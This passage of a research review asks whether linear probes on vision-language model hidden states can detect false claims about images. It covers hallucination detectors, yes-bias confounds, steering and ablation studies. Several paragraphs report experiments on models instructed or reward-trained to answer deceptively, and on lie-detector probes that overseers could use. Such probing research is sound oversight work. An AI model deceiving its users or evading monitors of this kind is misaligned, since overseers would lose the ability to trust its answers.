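Researchers can test whether text and images share a truth direction by applying the text probe unchanged to images. An image-trained probe's score cannot be used to distinguish the two image cases, because it is 0.92 in both. Training one probe on both kinds of evidence is also insufficient. In the perpendicular case, a probe along (1, 2) has an AUROC of about 0.90 on both text and images, although the two signals lie on different axes. Researchers can also compare the weights of the text and image probes by Mahalanobis cosine, which *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found to track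 transfer closely across truthfulness datasets.

### A matched design

A matched design tests the same claims with the evidence in different forms. Take the claim "The banana is blue". The model could judge it in four conditions:

- with a sentence saying that somebody painted the banana blue
- with a photograph of the blue banana
- with a blank image of the same size
- with a contradictory image, here a photograph of the same banana in yellow

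A full set would also include claims that the original photograph shows to be false, and for these the contradictory image makes the claim true. The researchers train a probe on one condition and test it on all four, then repeat this for each of the others. If they score every condition against the labels from the original photograph, different kinds of probe produce different patterns. For a probe trained on written evidence, we would expect these AUROCs:

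| What the probe reads | Text | Image | Blank image | Contradictory image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports the claim, in either form | High | High | 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Whether written evidence supports the claim | High | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How plausible the claim sounds | High | High | High | High |

Success on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. The blank and contradictory images can.

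In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) ran a behavioural experiment of this kind, without probes, on ten open-weight VLMs that reason in writing before they answer. They inserted one false statement, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue", at the start of the model's reasoning and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The text version replaced the photograph with a description of the scene that also covered surrounding objects, so the model had to find the relevant detail. They compared only questions that the model could answer in both forms without the false statement.

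On natural scenes, the models recovered from the false statement 50% of the time with the photograph and 86% with the description. Accuracy was 94% with a neutral opening sentence, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself. The gap between text and images was only about nine percentage points for charts and for mathematics problems. On natural scenes, one of the ten models did better with photographs than with descriptions.

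If a probe trained on text does worse on images, the model may be storing whether the statement matches the image along a different direction, or it may not have checked the image at all. Researchers should therefore record the model's answers alongside the probe's scores.

Researchers should also keep the probe fixed across conditions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a text-only model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes on ally trials and tested them on rival trials under 14 versions of the instructions. With a new probe for each version, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made the truth signal appear to reverse under some instructions. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Retraining the probe for every image condition in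 a VLM study could create a similar illusion.

### How much the wording gives away

A claim's wording may give its label away. "There is a chair in the image" is a better bet than "There is a giraffe in the image" if most of the photographs show living rooms. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how far such guessing can go. Garg trains ordinary classifiers on the words and letter sequences of each statement, without any language model, and calls the resulting accuracy the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible with the full input. A probe's normalised score is its share of the distance between them:

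U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, with a ceiling of 1. Wording alone predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.46 for city statements and 0.65 for Spanish translations, where chance is about 0.5. The translation figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.52 to 0.76). For number comparisons, the floors were 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", so we learn almost nothing about the model when a probe trained on these comparisons scores 0.99 on them.

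The same probe's success on another dataset is much stronger evidence. When Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.49. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97, so U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. After training on city statements and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, while the probes for the two larger models scored 0.96 and 0.99. Surface wording therefore does not explain why these truth directions transfer.

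A floor can also fall far below chance. After training on "larger than" statements, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because a large first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe may have learned a similar cue, since it scored 0.07 on the same test. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55.

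For claims about images, researchers can balance the data so that wording alone predicts the label no better than chance. For example, they can pair each of two photographs, one of a yellow banana and one of a blue banana, with both "The banana is yellow" and "The banana is blue". Each claim is then true once and false once. Each photograph also appears with one true claim and one false one, so the photograph alone doesn't predict the label either.

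The balanced set also makes a linear probe's success more informative. Suppose the hidden state were just the sum of one part that depends on the claim and another that depends on the picture. The probe's scores for the two true pairings would then have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairings, so it could not rank both true pairings above both false ones. If a linear probe can do this, the model must have already combined the claim with the picture in the hidden state.

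### The habit of saying yes

A vision-language model's hidden state at the end of the prompt also carries information about its upcoming answer. If the model answers most questions correctly, "yes" mostly coincides with true claims and "no" with false ones, so a truth probe may only be detecting the upcoming answer. If the model outputs "yes" to every question about whether an object is in the image, its answer is wrong exactly when the object is absent, so a probe for whether the answer is correct may only be detecting absence.

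Jayabahu's game shows how such an overlap can mislead. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned from rewards to give rivals the wrong bit every time. Probes trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, but probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The jointly trained probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the true bit from the called-for answer may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt stated the bit outright, so these probes may have been detecting a stored copy of it.

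Jayabahu also changed the answer code on every trial, and the same method would work for images. The prompt might tell the model to reply K if the picture supports the claim and L if it doesn't, with new letters each time. This prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting the word "yes". Changing the code doesn't separate what the picture shows from what the model concludes about it, so the test set also needs claims that the model gets wrong.

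A probe can pass several such checks and still fail another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested whether text-only probes confuse lying with three other properties, including compliance, and found that nearly all earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. On Gemma 4, one of Cooney's probes was almost perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on another, in which the system prompt gave no clue whether a reply was truthful.

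### Claims that need no image, and the modality offset

A model can judge "The sky is blue" or "The stop sign is red" correctly without looking at the picture. *MoGround* (2026), a test of how VLMs handle distracting inputs, screened for this by having a model answer each multiple-choice question with the image alone, the text alone and both together, under the same instructions. It kept only questions whose three answers showed dependence on a single modality. The model had to guess when it was unsure, so some lucky guesses may have been counted as knowledge.

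Screening is riskier with yes-or-no claims. If researchers drop every claim that the model judges correctly without the image, the model's language prior is wrong about every remaining claim, and a probe could predict the labels perfectly by inverting that prior. Balanced pairs avoid this problem because each claim is true with one picture and false with the other, so the prior can't predict the label.

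The threshold failed in the worked example because of the modality offset, with text claims averaging 0 on the truth direction and image claims averaging 4. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) found that in real models, the hidden state at the answer position can reveal the input type almost perfectly for audio and images. If most of the text claims in a joint training set are true and most of the image claims are false, a probe can score well by detecting images. Researchers can prevent this by using equal numbers of true and false claims in each modality.

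The usual correction is to subtract each modality's average hidden state before applying the probe. In the example, this moves the average scores of true and false image claims to +1 and −1, and the text threshold of 0 then gives 84% accuracy. The correction doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the two modalities have similar shares of true claims. If 80% of the image claims were true, their average score would be 4.6 instead of 4. Subtracting 4.6 would cut the accuracy to 71%, below the 80% from calling every claim true. An overseer monitoring a model won't know in advance what share of the claims are true. A result that depends on this correction is therefore evidence that text and images share a truth direction, but not that the text threshold works on images without correction.

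### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that VLMs often give the same answer after the relevant part of an image changes, even when a linear probe on the vision encoder detects the change.

Within a truth direction, too, what researchers can read may differ from what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the text-only model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. In the model's hidden states, t_G, the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 flipped 18% of the model's answers, so the model was using something along that direction.

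The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

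Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of 16 features and counted the flipped answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12% of answers. Removing those most closely aligned with the probe flipped only about 6%, although it changed the probe's score three times as much. Removing random features flipped about 1%. Alignment predicted these flips poorly, partly because it doesn't measure how active a feature is. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

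In a run of 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy, which was 40% because the model had been told to answer incorrectly, fell to 33%. Removing the features reduced the model's leaning towards "True" without making it more honest. The study covers one model at one layer, but it gives a good reason to measure a direction's effect on answers directly rather than infer it from a probe's weights or accuracy.

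Directions from text can affect what a VLM says about an image. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a "red" direction from the text-only model Gemma-2-9B and added it to the visual tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM built on that model. The image was plain yellow-orange. As they increased the strength of the direction, the model's preferred answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. Directions for spatial relations, also from text-only models, raised accuracy by up to 7.3 percentage points on questions about where objects are. Some other combinations of model and method gave no improvement or slightly lowered accuracy.

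Steering that works for "red" may not work for "true", because truth depends on how a claim relates to the scene, while colour and position are properties of the scene itself. A steering test for truth would have to rule out the possibility that steering just makes the model more likely to answer "yes". If the test varies which answer letter means that the picture supports the claim, steering towards "true" should make the model favour whichever letter has that meaning, and should do so more than a random direction of the same length. Claims that the model initially gets wrong should be analysed separately, because in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering had little effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer and the largest effects where it was already confident of the right one.

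## Can hidden states reveal that a claim about an image is false?

Hidden states in several vision-language models can reveal that a claim about an image is false. On some tests, probes of these states separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.95. Researchers trained and tested these probes on images, so the results don't establish whether the information lies along a truth direction found in text.

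### Catching a false object before the model names it

Captions are useful for studying false claims because a single word can make a caption false. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to detect hallucinated objects just before a VLM named them. They asked three VLMs (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2) to describe images. For each object a model named, they stored the hidden state at the preceding token, from which the model had predicted the noun. If a model writes "a dog beside a lamp", the state for "lamp" is the one at the second "a".

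A state counted as hallucinated if the image's reference description did not mention the object, and as truthful if it did. The labels are imperfect because a lamp that is in the image but missing from the description counts as a hallucination. For MiniGPT-4, the labelling gave 2,716 states of each kind.

The detector is a small network with three layers. It takes the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state at layer 16, in the middle of the backbone, and reduces them to 128, then 64, then a single score. On balanced data it got more than 20% of cases wrong. Duan and colleagues cared more about how it behaves at a strict threshold, since most object words in a caption are correct and false alarms would spoil good text. They measured this with a likelihood ratio:

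LR+ = (share of hallucinated objects flagged) / (share of real objects flagged)

With the threshold set to flag 1% of real objects, the ratio was close to 20, so the detector flagged about 20% of the hallucinated ones. About 10% of the object words in MiniGPT-4's captions are hallucinated. In 1,000 object words, the detector would therefore flag 20 of the 100 hallucinated ones and 9 of the 900 real ones. Roughly two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the other 80 hallucinations.

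TruthPrInt uses these flags to change what the model writes:

1. The model writes a sentence, and the detector scores the state before each object word.
2. If the detector flags an object, the program goes back to the token in that sentence that the model chose with the least confidence.
3. The program replaces this token with the model's next choice, and the model continues from there.
4. If five such attempts don't produce a clean sentence, the program takes the attempt with the fewest flags and replaces the flagged object with the model's next choice.

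The share of captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 29.5% to 16.9% for MiniGPT-4, from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. The method hardly helped MiniGPT-4 on POPE's yes-or-no questions, where a one-word answer leaves little to go back and rewrite. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, rose from 60.7% to 61.0%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement in captions comes from the hidden states. Duan and colleagues go back to the least confident token because they believe that low confidence tends to precede hallucinations, but their own measurements show the opposite. In MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence earlier in the sentence averaged 0.39 before hallucinated objects and 0.31 before real ones, and it was also higher before hallucinated objects in the other two models. They also don't compare the detector with one that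 raises flags at random, which would show how much rewriting helps by itself.

### Do different models share "generic truthful directions"?

The evidence from Duan and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that "generic truthful directions" exist across VLMs. Their detector is non-linear, so its success doesn't show that hallucinated and truthful states separate along any one direction. It also transferred poorly when they trained it on one model's hidden states and applied it unchanged to another model describing a different set of images.

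To improve transfer, they added an alignment step called ComnHallu. It starts with unlabelled hidden states from both the training model and the test model. For each model, it subtracts the average state, scales every state to the same length and finds the 64 directions along which the states vary most. These directions form the columns of two matrices, K_train and K_test. A hidden state h from the test model then becomes a list of 64 numbers:

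z = hᵀ · K_test · (K_testᵀ · K_train)

The formula projects h onto the space spanned by the test model's 64 main directions, then measures the result along the training model's 64 main directions. The detector trains on the training model's states, also measured along those 64 directions. After this alignment, the detector again picked out hallucinations in the new models with few false alarms.

The models therefore have some structure in common, but a detector can use it only after it has been given hidden states from the new model. The common structure may come from the models' language backbones, since all three belong to the Llama family. However, Duan and colleagues also reported fewer hallucinations in two VLMs with other backbones. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 12.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 13.2% to 3.2% for InternVL-2.5. But the formula only works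 if both models' hidden states have the same number of entries, and Qwen2-VL's have fewer than MiniGPT-4's. Duan and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

When a user asks a question about a picture, it is natural to label the whole answer as correct or incorrect. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) built the VLM Reliability Probe, a set of tools for comparing several signals of whether an answer is correct. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

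They first tested the popular intuition that a model is more likely to be right when its attention concentrates on one part of the image, and found almost no correlation. For each layer, they measured how widely attention spread over the image patches and how many separate clusters it formed. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of clusters. Attention still mattered to the answers, since masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A model can attend to the right object and still misjudge it, and it can answer "Is this a rainy day?" correctly with its attention scattered over the whole scene.

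Hidden states were far more informative. Mann and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model's answer was right, using the adversarial split of POPE, in which the absent objects are ones that often occur alongside the objects in the picture. They chose the best layer for each model on separate validation data. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
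| Shape of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

There are two reasons to be cautious about the highest scores. First, the test set was probably small. The split had 1,000 questions, and Mann and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing. Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so a test set of 200 would contain only about 25 wrong answers. Second, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer. This appears to be layer 31, the same layer it recommends for probing LLaVA, but the paper doesn't explain the gap between 0.620 and 0.956.

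The lead over simpler signals may be smaller than the table suggests. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words, to detect hallucinations on POPE. The AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.77. Mann and colleagues obtained 0.50 with a similar measure on the same model. The two teams may have computed entropy over different tokens or used different splits of POPE, but at least one of these baselines poorly reflects how well output probabilities can detect hallucinations.

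POPE also seems to be an easy test for probes. Zhang and colleagues ran a plain probe of internal representations on four VLMs and four benchmarks. They compared it with their own detector, which reads the output of every attention head and squeezes it through a narrow layer to discard irrelevant detail. The average AUROCs were:

| Benchmark | Task | Plain probe | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes-or-no questions about objects | 0.94 | 0.96 |
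| AMBER | Questions about objects, attributes and relations | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| M-HalDetect | Free descriptions | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| COCO captions | Free descriptions | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.95 on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect a false claim about a colour, a spatial relation or an object in a long description.

### How much could a habit of saying yes explain?

If a model leans towards "yes", a probe can predict its errors partly by detecting the answer the model is about to give. Mann and colleagues did not control for this, but we can work out the most it could contribute.

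Take 1,000 POPE questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. At Qwen2-VL's accuracy of 87.4%, 126 answers are wrong. Suppose that all of these are "yes" answers. The 874 correct answers then consist of 500 "yes" and 374 "no". A probe that detects only the upcoming answer, and treats "no" as the safer one, ranks a correct "no" above every error. It ties a correct "yes" with every error, and a tie counts as half:

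AUROC = 374/874 + ½ × 500/874 = 0.71

The real figure is probably lower, because models also make the opposite mistake. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, published a breakdown of answers for another VLM, InternVL3-8B, on 100 POPE questions:

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 47 | 3 |
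| Object absent | 10 | 40 |

With these counts, a probe that detects only the answer reaches 0.61, and one that detects only whether the object is present reaches 0.65. A linear probe that adds the two signals, so that "the model will answer 'yes'" and "the object is absent" both raise its error score, reaches 0.77. It ranks the ten false "yes" answers above every correct answer, but the three false "no" answers below every correct answer.

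A habit of saying yes cannot by itself produce a score of 0.97 at Qwen2-VL's accuracy, but it can make the probe's task easier. A linear probe that adds these two signals can score close to 1.0 if nearly all errors are false "yes" answers, but it does no better than chance if the model makes both kinds of error equally often.

Scoring the "yes" answers separately would show whether the probe tracks grounded truth. These answers all have the same wording, so information about the upcoming word could not improve the probe's score. A "yes" is correct exactly when the object is present, so a probe that ranked correct answers above incorrect ones would be tracking grounded truth. None of these studies reports that comparison.

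### Predicting errors before the answer begins

HALP, the eight-model study by Kogilathota and colleagues, addresses nearly the same question as Mann and colleagues' probes, but with much more varied data. Its 10,000 questions come from six benchmarks, and about two-thirds are yes-or-no. GPT-4 labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. For yes-or-no questions, the label effectively records whether the answer was correct.

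The final text token was usually the best of the three places that Kogilathota and colleagues probed, but the AUROCs differ by model, as these four illustrate:

| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token | Final text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

A score of 0.79 from the encoder alone is striking because the probe has no access to the question. It can succeed only by recognising images on which the model tends to fail. Some images are harder than others, but the probe could also be picking up differences between benchmarks, which use different kinds of image and different kinds of task. Hallucination rates ranged from 5.9% to 46.9% across kinds of task, and were highest for questions about video and the order of events.

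The same concern applies to probes on the final text token. In Gemma 3, their AUROC rose steadily from 0.72 at the earliest layer to 0.93 at the last, as one would expect if the model gradually combines the question with the picture. In LLaVA-Next, it started at chance and reached 0.85 a quarter of the way through the layers. But in Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Phi-4, the AUROC was already 0.86 at the earliest layer. If these models resemble the LLaVA models in which researchers have traced the flow of visual information, little of it should have reached the final token by then. The probes may be detecting the type of question instead. Kogilathota and colleagues don't report a probe or classifier that uses only the question's text, so we can't tell how much this contributes to the scores.

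When each type of task was scored separately, the AUROC averaged over the models was still 0.86 for both questions about attributes and general visual understanding, the two largest groups. Recognising the type of task cannot explain these scores, though finer differences in wording might. The AUROC fell to 0.69 for questions that require knowledge of people, places or artworks, and to 0.46 for video and the order of events. The probes were worst on the types of task that the models failed most often.

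At the threshold that best balanced missed hallucinations against false alarms, Gemma 3's probe caught 71% of hallucinations, and 57% of its flags were correct. For Molmo, the figures were 80% and 54%. Kogilathota and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same data they used to report the results, so the probes would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

### Answers that don't depend on the image

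VLMs sometimes answer a question about an image confidently, and even correctly, without being given the image. Researchers call this a mirage. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether hidden states reveal when a model has the image but doesn't rely on it. This is a separate question from whether the answer is true.

Nobody can observe that property directly, so they used a proxy. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the with-image response as mirage-like. If the model responded without the image that it could not tell, they labelled the with-image response as non-mirage. They dropped the cases in between. The proxy will sometimes be wrong, because a model that guesses correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one.

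Wording could easily give these labels away, so they asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to rephrase each question in four ways. They kept a question if at least one version produced a mirage-like response and another a non-mirage response. This gave pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the runs with the image, and compared them with a simple text classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the model's response. On the three benchmarks with enough data, the accuracies (with chance at 50%) were:

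| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology questions | 75% | 62% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college-level questions | 65% | 58% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, expert medical questions | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology questions | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, college-level questions | 58% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, expert medical questions | 57% | 45% |

The probes score higher in every comparison, though some of the margins are tiny and the Ovis result on expert medical questions uses only 18 training examples. Ben-Levi and colleagues also gave the probes an advantage by trying three ways of averaging hidden states over tokens and reporting the one with the best test accuracy, which tends to inflate scores. When they trained on all their examples instead of matched pairs, the text classifier usually did better than the linear probe. With Qwen on radiology questions,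 for example, it scored 77% and the probe 61%. Without the matched pairs, then, surface wording would have been enough to explain the probes' accuracy.

Another set of probes, which used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, reached 98%. But Ben-Levi and colleagues had defined the labels partly by whether the model responded, without the image, that it couldn't answer. The probes had access to that run and could detect this response, so the 98% may overstate how well they detect false claims.

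The clearest signal came from the radiology questions, where the text offers few clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the model produces some mirages by answering from its language prior, and others by building a false picture internally and answering as though it had seen an image. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by changing the hidden states.

### Do these signals control the answer?

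Mann and colleagues tested whether a model depends on the information a probe detects by setting selected entries of the hidden state, which they call neurons, to zero. In LLaVA, they zeroed the five neurons with the largest weights in the layer 31 probe. Accuracy on questions that ask the model to identify an object fell from 100% to 91.7%, while zeroing five random neurons had no effect. Accuracy over all 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four fewer correct answers.

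Removing the top ten neurons lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and left Qwen2-VL's unchanged. Removing about half the entries at random lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by one point and slightly raised Qwen2-VL's. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates the information in a fragile place near the end, while the other two models spread it widely. That may be right, but the tests on PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL used only 100 questions, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 55% before anything was removed. If Qwen2-VL was mostly guessing, the removals could not have lowered its accuracy much.

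Liu and colleagues made a more thorough attempt to find the parts of a VLM that cause false "yes" answers. They studied five VLMs, with 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. Each question went through the model in three ways: normally, with enough noise on the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and with the noise but with one component's output restored from the normal run. A component is the attention or the small network in one layer. Its effect is how far restoring it moves the model towards the correct answer:

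effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy), where Δ = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong one

If "no" is correct, and "yes" and "no" have equal scores in the noisy run, Δ is 0. If restoring a component puts "no" ahead by 1.5, that component's effect is +1.5. Liu and colleagues sorted the components by comparing these effects between questions the model got right and questions on which it hallucinated. Components with larger effects on the right answers formed a "grounding pathway", and those with larger effects on the hallucinations formed a "hallucination pathway". Each model had between 26 and 48 such components in total.

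Between 61% and 83% of the effects in the grounding pathway were positive for correct answers, compared with only 21% to 33% for hallucinated ones. Liu and colleagues infer that representations that should carry visual evidence have come to carry the false answer. However, part of this reversal follows from the method. When a model hallucinates, its normal run favours the wrong answer, so restoring any component that carries that answer will push the model towards it.

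Their intervention is stronger evidence. They multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5 while the model ran. In LLaVA-v1.6, they scaled down only the ten strongest of the pathway's 30 components. On 400 new questions, the rate of false "yes" answers fell by between 40% and 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The false "yes" rate fell most in Llama 3.2 Vision, by 14 percentage points. In LLaVA it fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of only about four answers. Scaling down the same number of random components did not reduce the rate in any of the three models where they tested this. Removing the grounding pathway entirely reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

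The intervention probably makes a model both better at judging what is in the picture and more inclined to say "no". If it only removed false "yes" answers, accuracy should rise, so a drop in accuracy means that the model also began to miss objects that were there. But a general shift towards "no" should reduce false "yes" answers of every kind, and the results on AMBER were selective. The same intervention cut false claims about relations by 36% to 47% in three models, but it improved answers about attributes in only two.

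The study also offers evidence on whether a single direction controls these answers, because Liu and colleagues tried steering the models along one direction per component or attention head. A method based on linear probes reduced false "yes" answers by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling down whole components. On InternVL3-8B, the probe-based method did slightly better than scaling, reducing false "yes" answers by 11 points. But accuracy also fell by one point, which on a balanced test means that the model's miss rate for objects that were present rose by about 13 points.

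They also removed the difference between the average hallucinated state and the average correct one, which is closely related to the mass-mean direction that Marks and Tegmark used to relabel written statements. Removing it did not reduce false "yes" answers in any of the three models tested. The strongest single direction accounted for 45% to 69% of the variation in the hallucinated states, depending on the model. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts many of these errors even though much of what causes them lies outside that direction.

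### A model that registers an absent lamp and still says yes

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment showing how far a model's answers can depart from its internal representation of a picture. The experimenter showed 39 pictures to LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked about an object that was not in them, such as "Is there a lamp in this image?" The model said "yes" all 39 times, and also said "yes" all 39 times when the object was there.

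To see what the model held about each picture, the experimenter used the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic. The lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state would alter the probability of each word the model might produce now or later, averaged over many inputs. It uses these estimates to turn a hidden state into a ranking of the model's 32,000 vocabulary entries. Applied to the visual tokens, it gave these median ranks, where a lower number means a stronger signal:

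| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| Not in the picture, but named in the question | 111 |
| Neither in the picture nor in the question | 430 |

Naming an absent object made its word more prominent, but still much less prominent than the words for objects in the image. A simpler method, which converts the hidden state directly into word scores, gave the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens.

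The model could also use this information when the question required it. When asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, it answered correctly 75 times out of 78. In two of the three apparent errors, it answered "Dalmatian" instead of "dog".

At the position where the model picks its answer, however, its lean towards "yes" was nearly the same whether the object was present or absent. In both cases, the lean began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. A probe that read only this lean could not have distinguished present from absent objects, although a probe on the visual tokens could have.

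The experimenter also swapped the directions for two words in the hidden states of the prompt and the image, which changed how the model described the picture. Swapping "dog" and "cat" made the model describe a Dalmatian on a field as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. So the model uses these object signals when it describes a scene, even though it did not use them when it answered "yes".

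The test covers one model and 39 pictures, and the experimenter put the question before the image, reversing the usual order, which may have strengthened the bias toward "yes". LLaVA-v1.6, a later model with a different backbone, falsely said "yes" to only about 5% of absent objects in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The signal shows that "lamp" is weakly present among the things the model has registered in the picture. That isn't quite a truth signal, because the model may not have compared this with the claim "there is a lamp" and represented the claim as false. The "yes" may come from a response bias that doesn't involve this comparison, in which case the model is failing to use information it has rather than knowingly giving a false answer.

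## Do vision-language models inherit truth signals from the text-only models they are built on?

Vision-language models keep much of the structure of the text-only models they are built on, but nobody appears to have tested directly whether they inherit a truth direction. A direct test would fit a truth direction on written statements, freeze it, and score it on claims that can only be checked against an image. Ten searches of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no such test, but they did not cover blogs or news, so an informal one may exist.

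A VLM inherits a truth direction only if the direction survives the training that turns a text model into a VLM. A direction fitted on Vicuna must still separate true from false sentences when LLaVA processes them. LLaVA must also use that direction when it judges a sentence against a photograph. Both conditions can be tested with existing materials, because Lyu and colleagues wrote a true and a false sentence for each of their matched photographs and descriptions. Researchers could fit the direction on Vicuna with the descriptions, then apply it to LLaVA with the descriptions and again with the photographs.

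The existing evidence is less direct. It concerns which parts of a model carry information about truth, whether vectors derived from text for properties other than truth affect how a VLM handles images, and whether a direction for refusing harmful requests works on images.

### Giving each attention head a Truth Score

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared text-only models with the VLMs built on them, one attention head at a time. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Vicuna-7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

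They gave each head a Truth Score as follows:

1. The model receives a context, a question and an answer. The context is a passage or an image, and the answer is either correct or hallucinated.
2. The researchers record the head's output x at the last token of the answer.
3. They train a linear probe on x, with weights θ, to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones.
4. They do this five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data. The average accuracy on the held-out data is the head's Truth Score.

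In one example, a passage includes the fact that the actress Isla Fisher was born in Oman, and the question is which star of a certain film was born there. The labels record grounded truth, so "Isla Fisher" counts as correct because the passage supports it. A head with a score of 0.5 carries no usable signal, and one with a score of 1.0 perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers.

Each "head" in Choi and colleagues' analysis may contain contributions from every head in the layer. They describe taking the vector after the layer's output matrix, which mixes the results of all the heads, and then cutting that vector into equal pieces. This matters for claims about what a particular head does, but less for a comparison between two closely related models.

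### How similar are the scores, and which probes saw images?

To compare two models, Choi and colleagues matched heads by position, pairing the fifth head of layer 12 in Vicuna, for example, with the fifth head of layer 12 in LLaVA. They then correlated the two sets of Truth Scores. Within a family, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98 when the same dataset was used for both models. The families were Vicuna with two LLaVA models, and Qwen2.5 with its vision-language and omni-modal versions.

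Some of these comparisons did not involve images. The appendix lists five set-ups built from three datasets: HaluEval (passages and questions), PhD (images with misleading descriptions), and RLHF-V (images with correct and incorrect answers).

| Datasets | Text-only model received | VLM received | Real images? |
|---|---|---|---|
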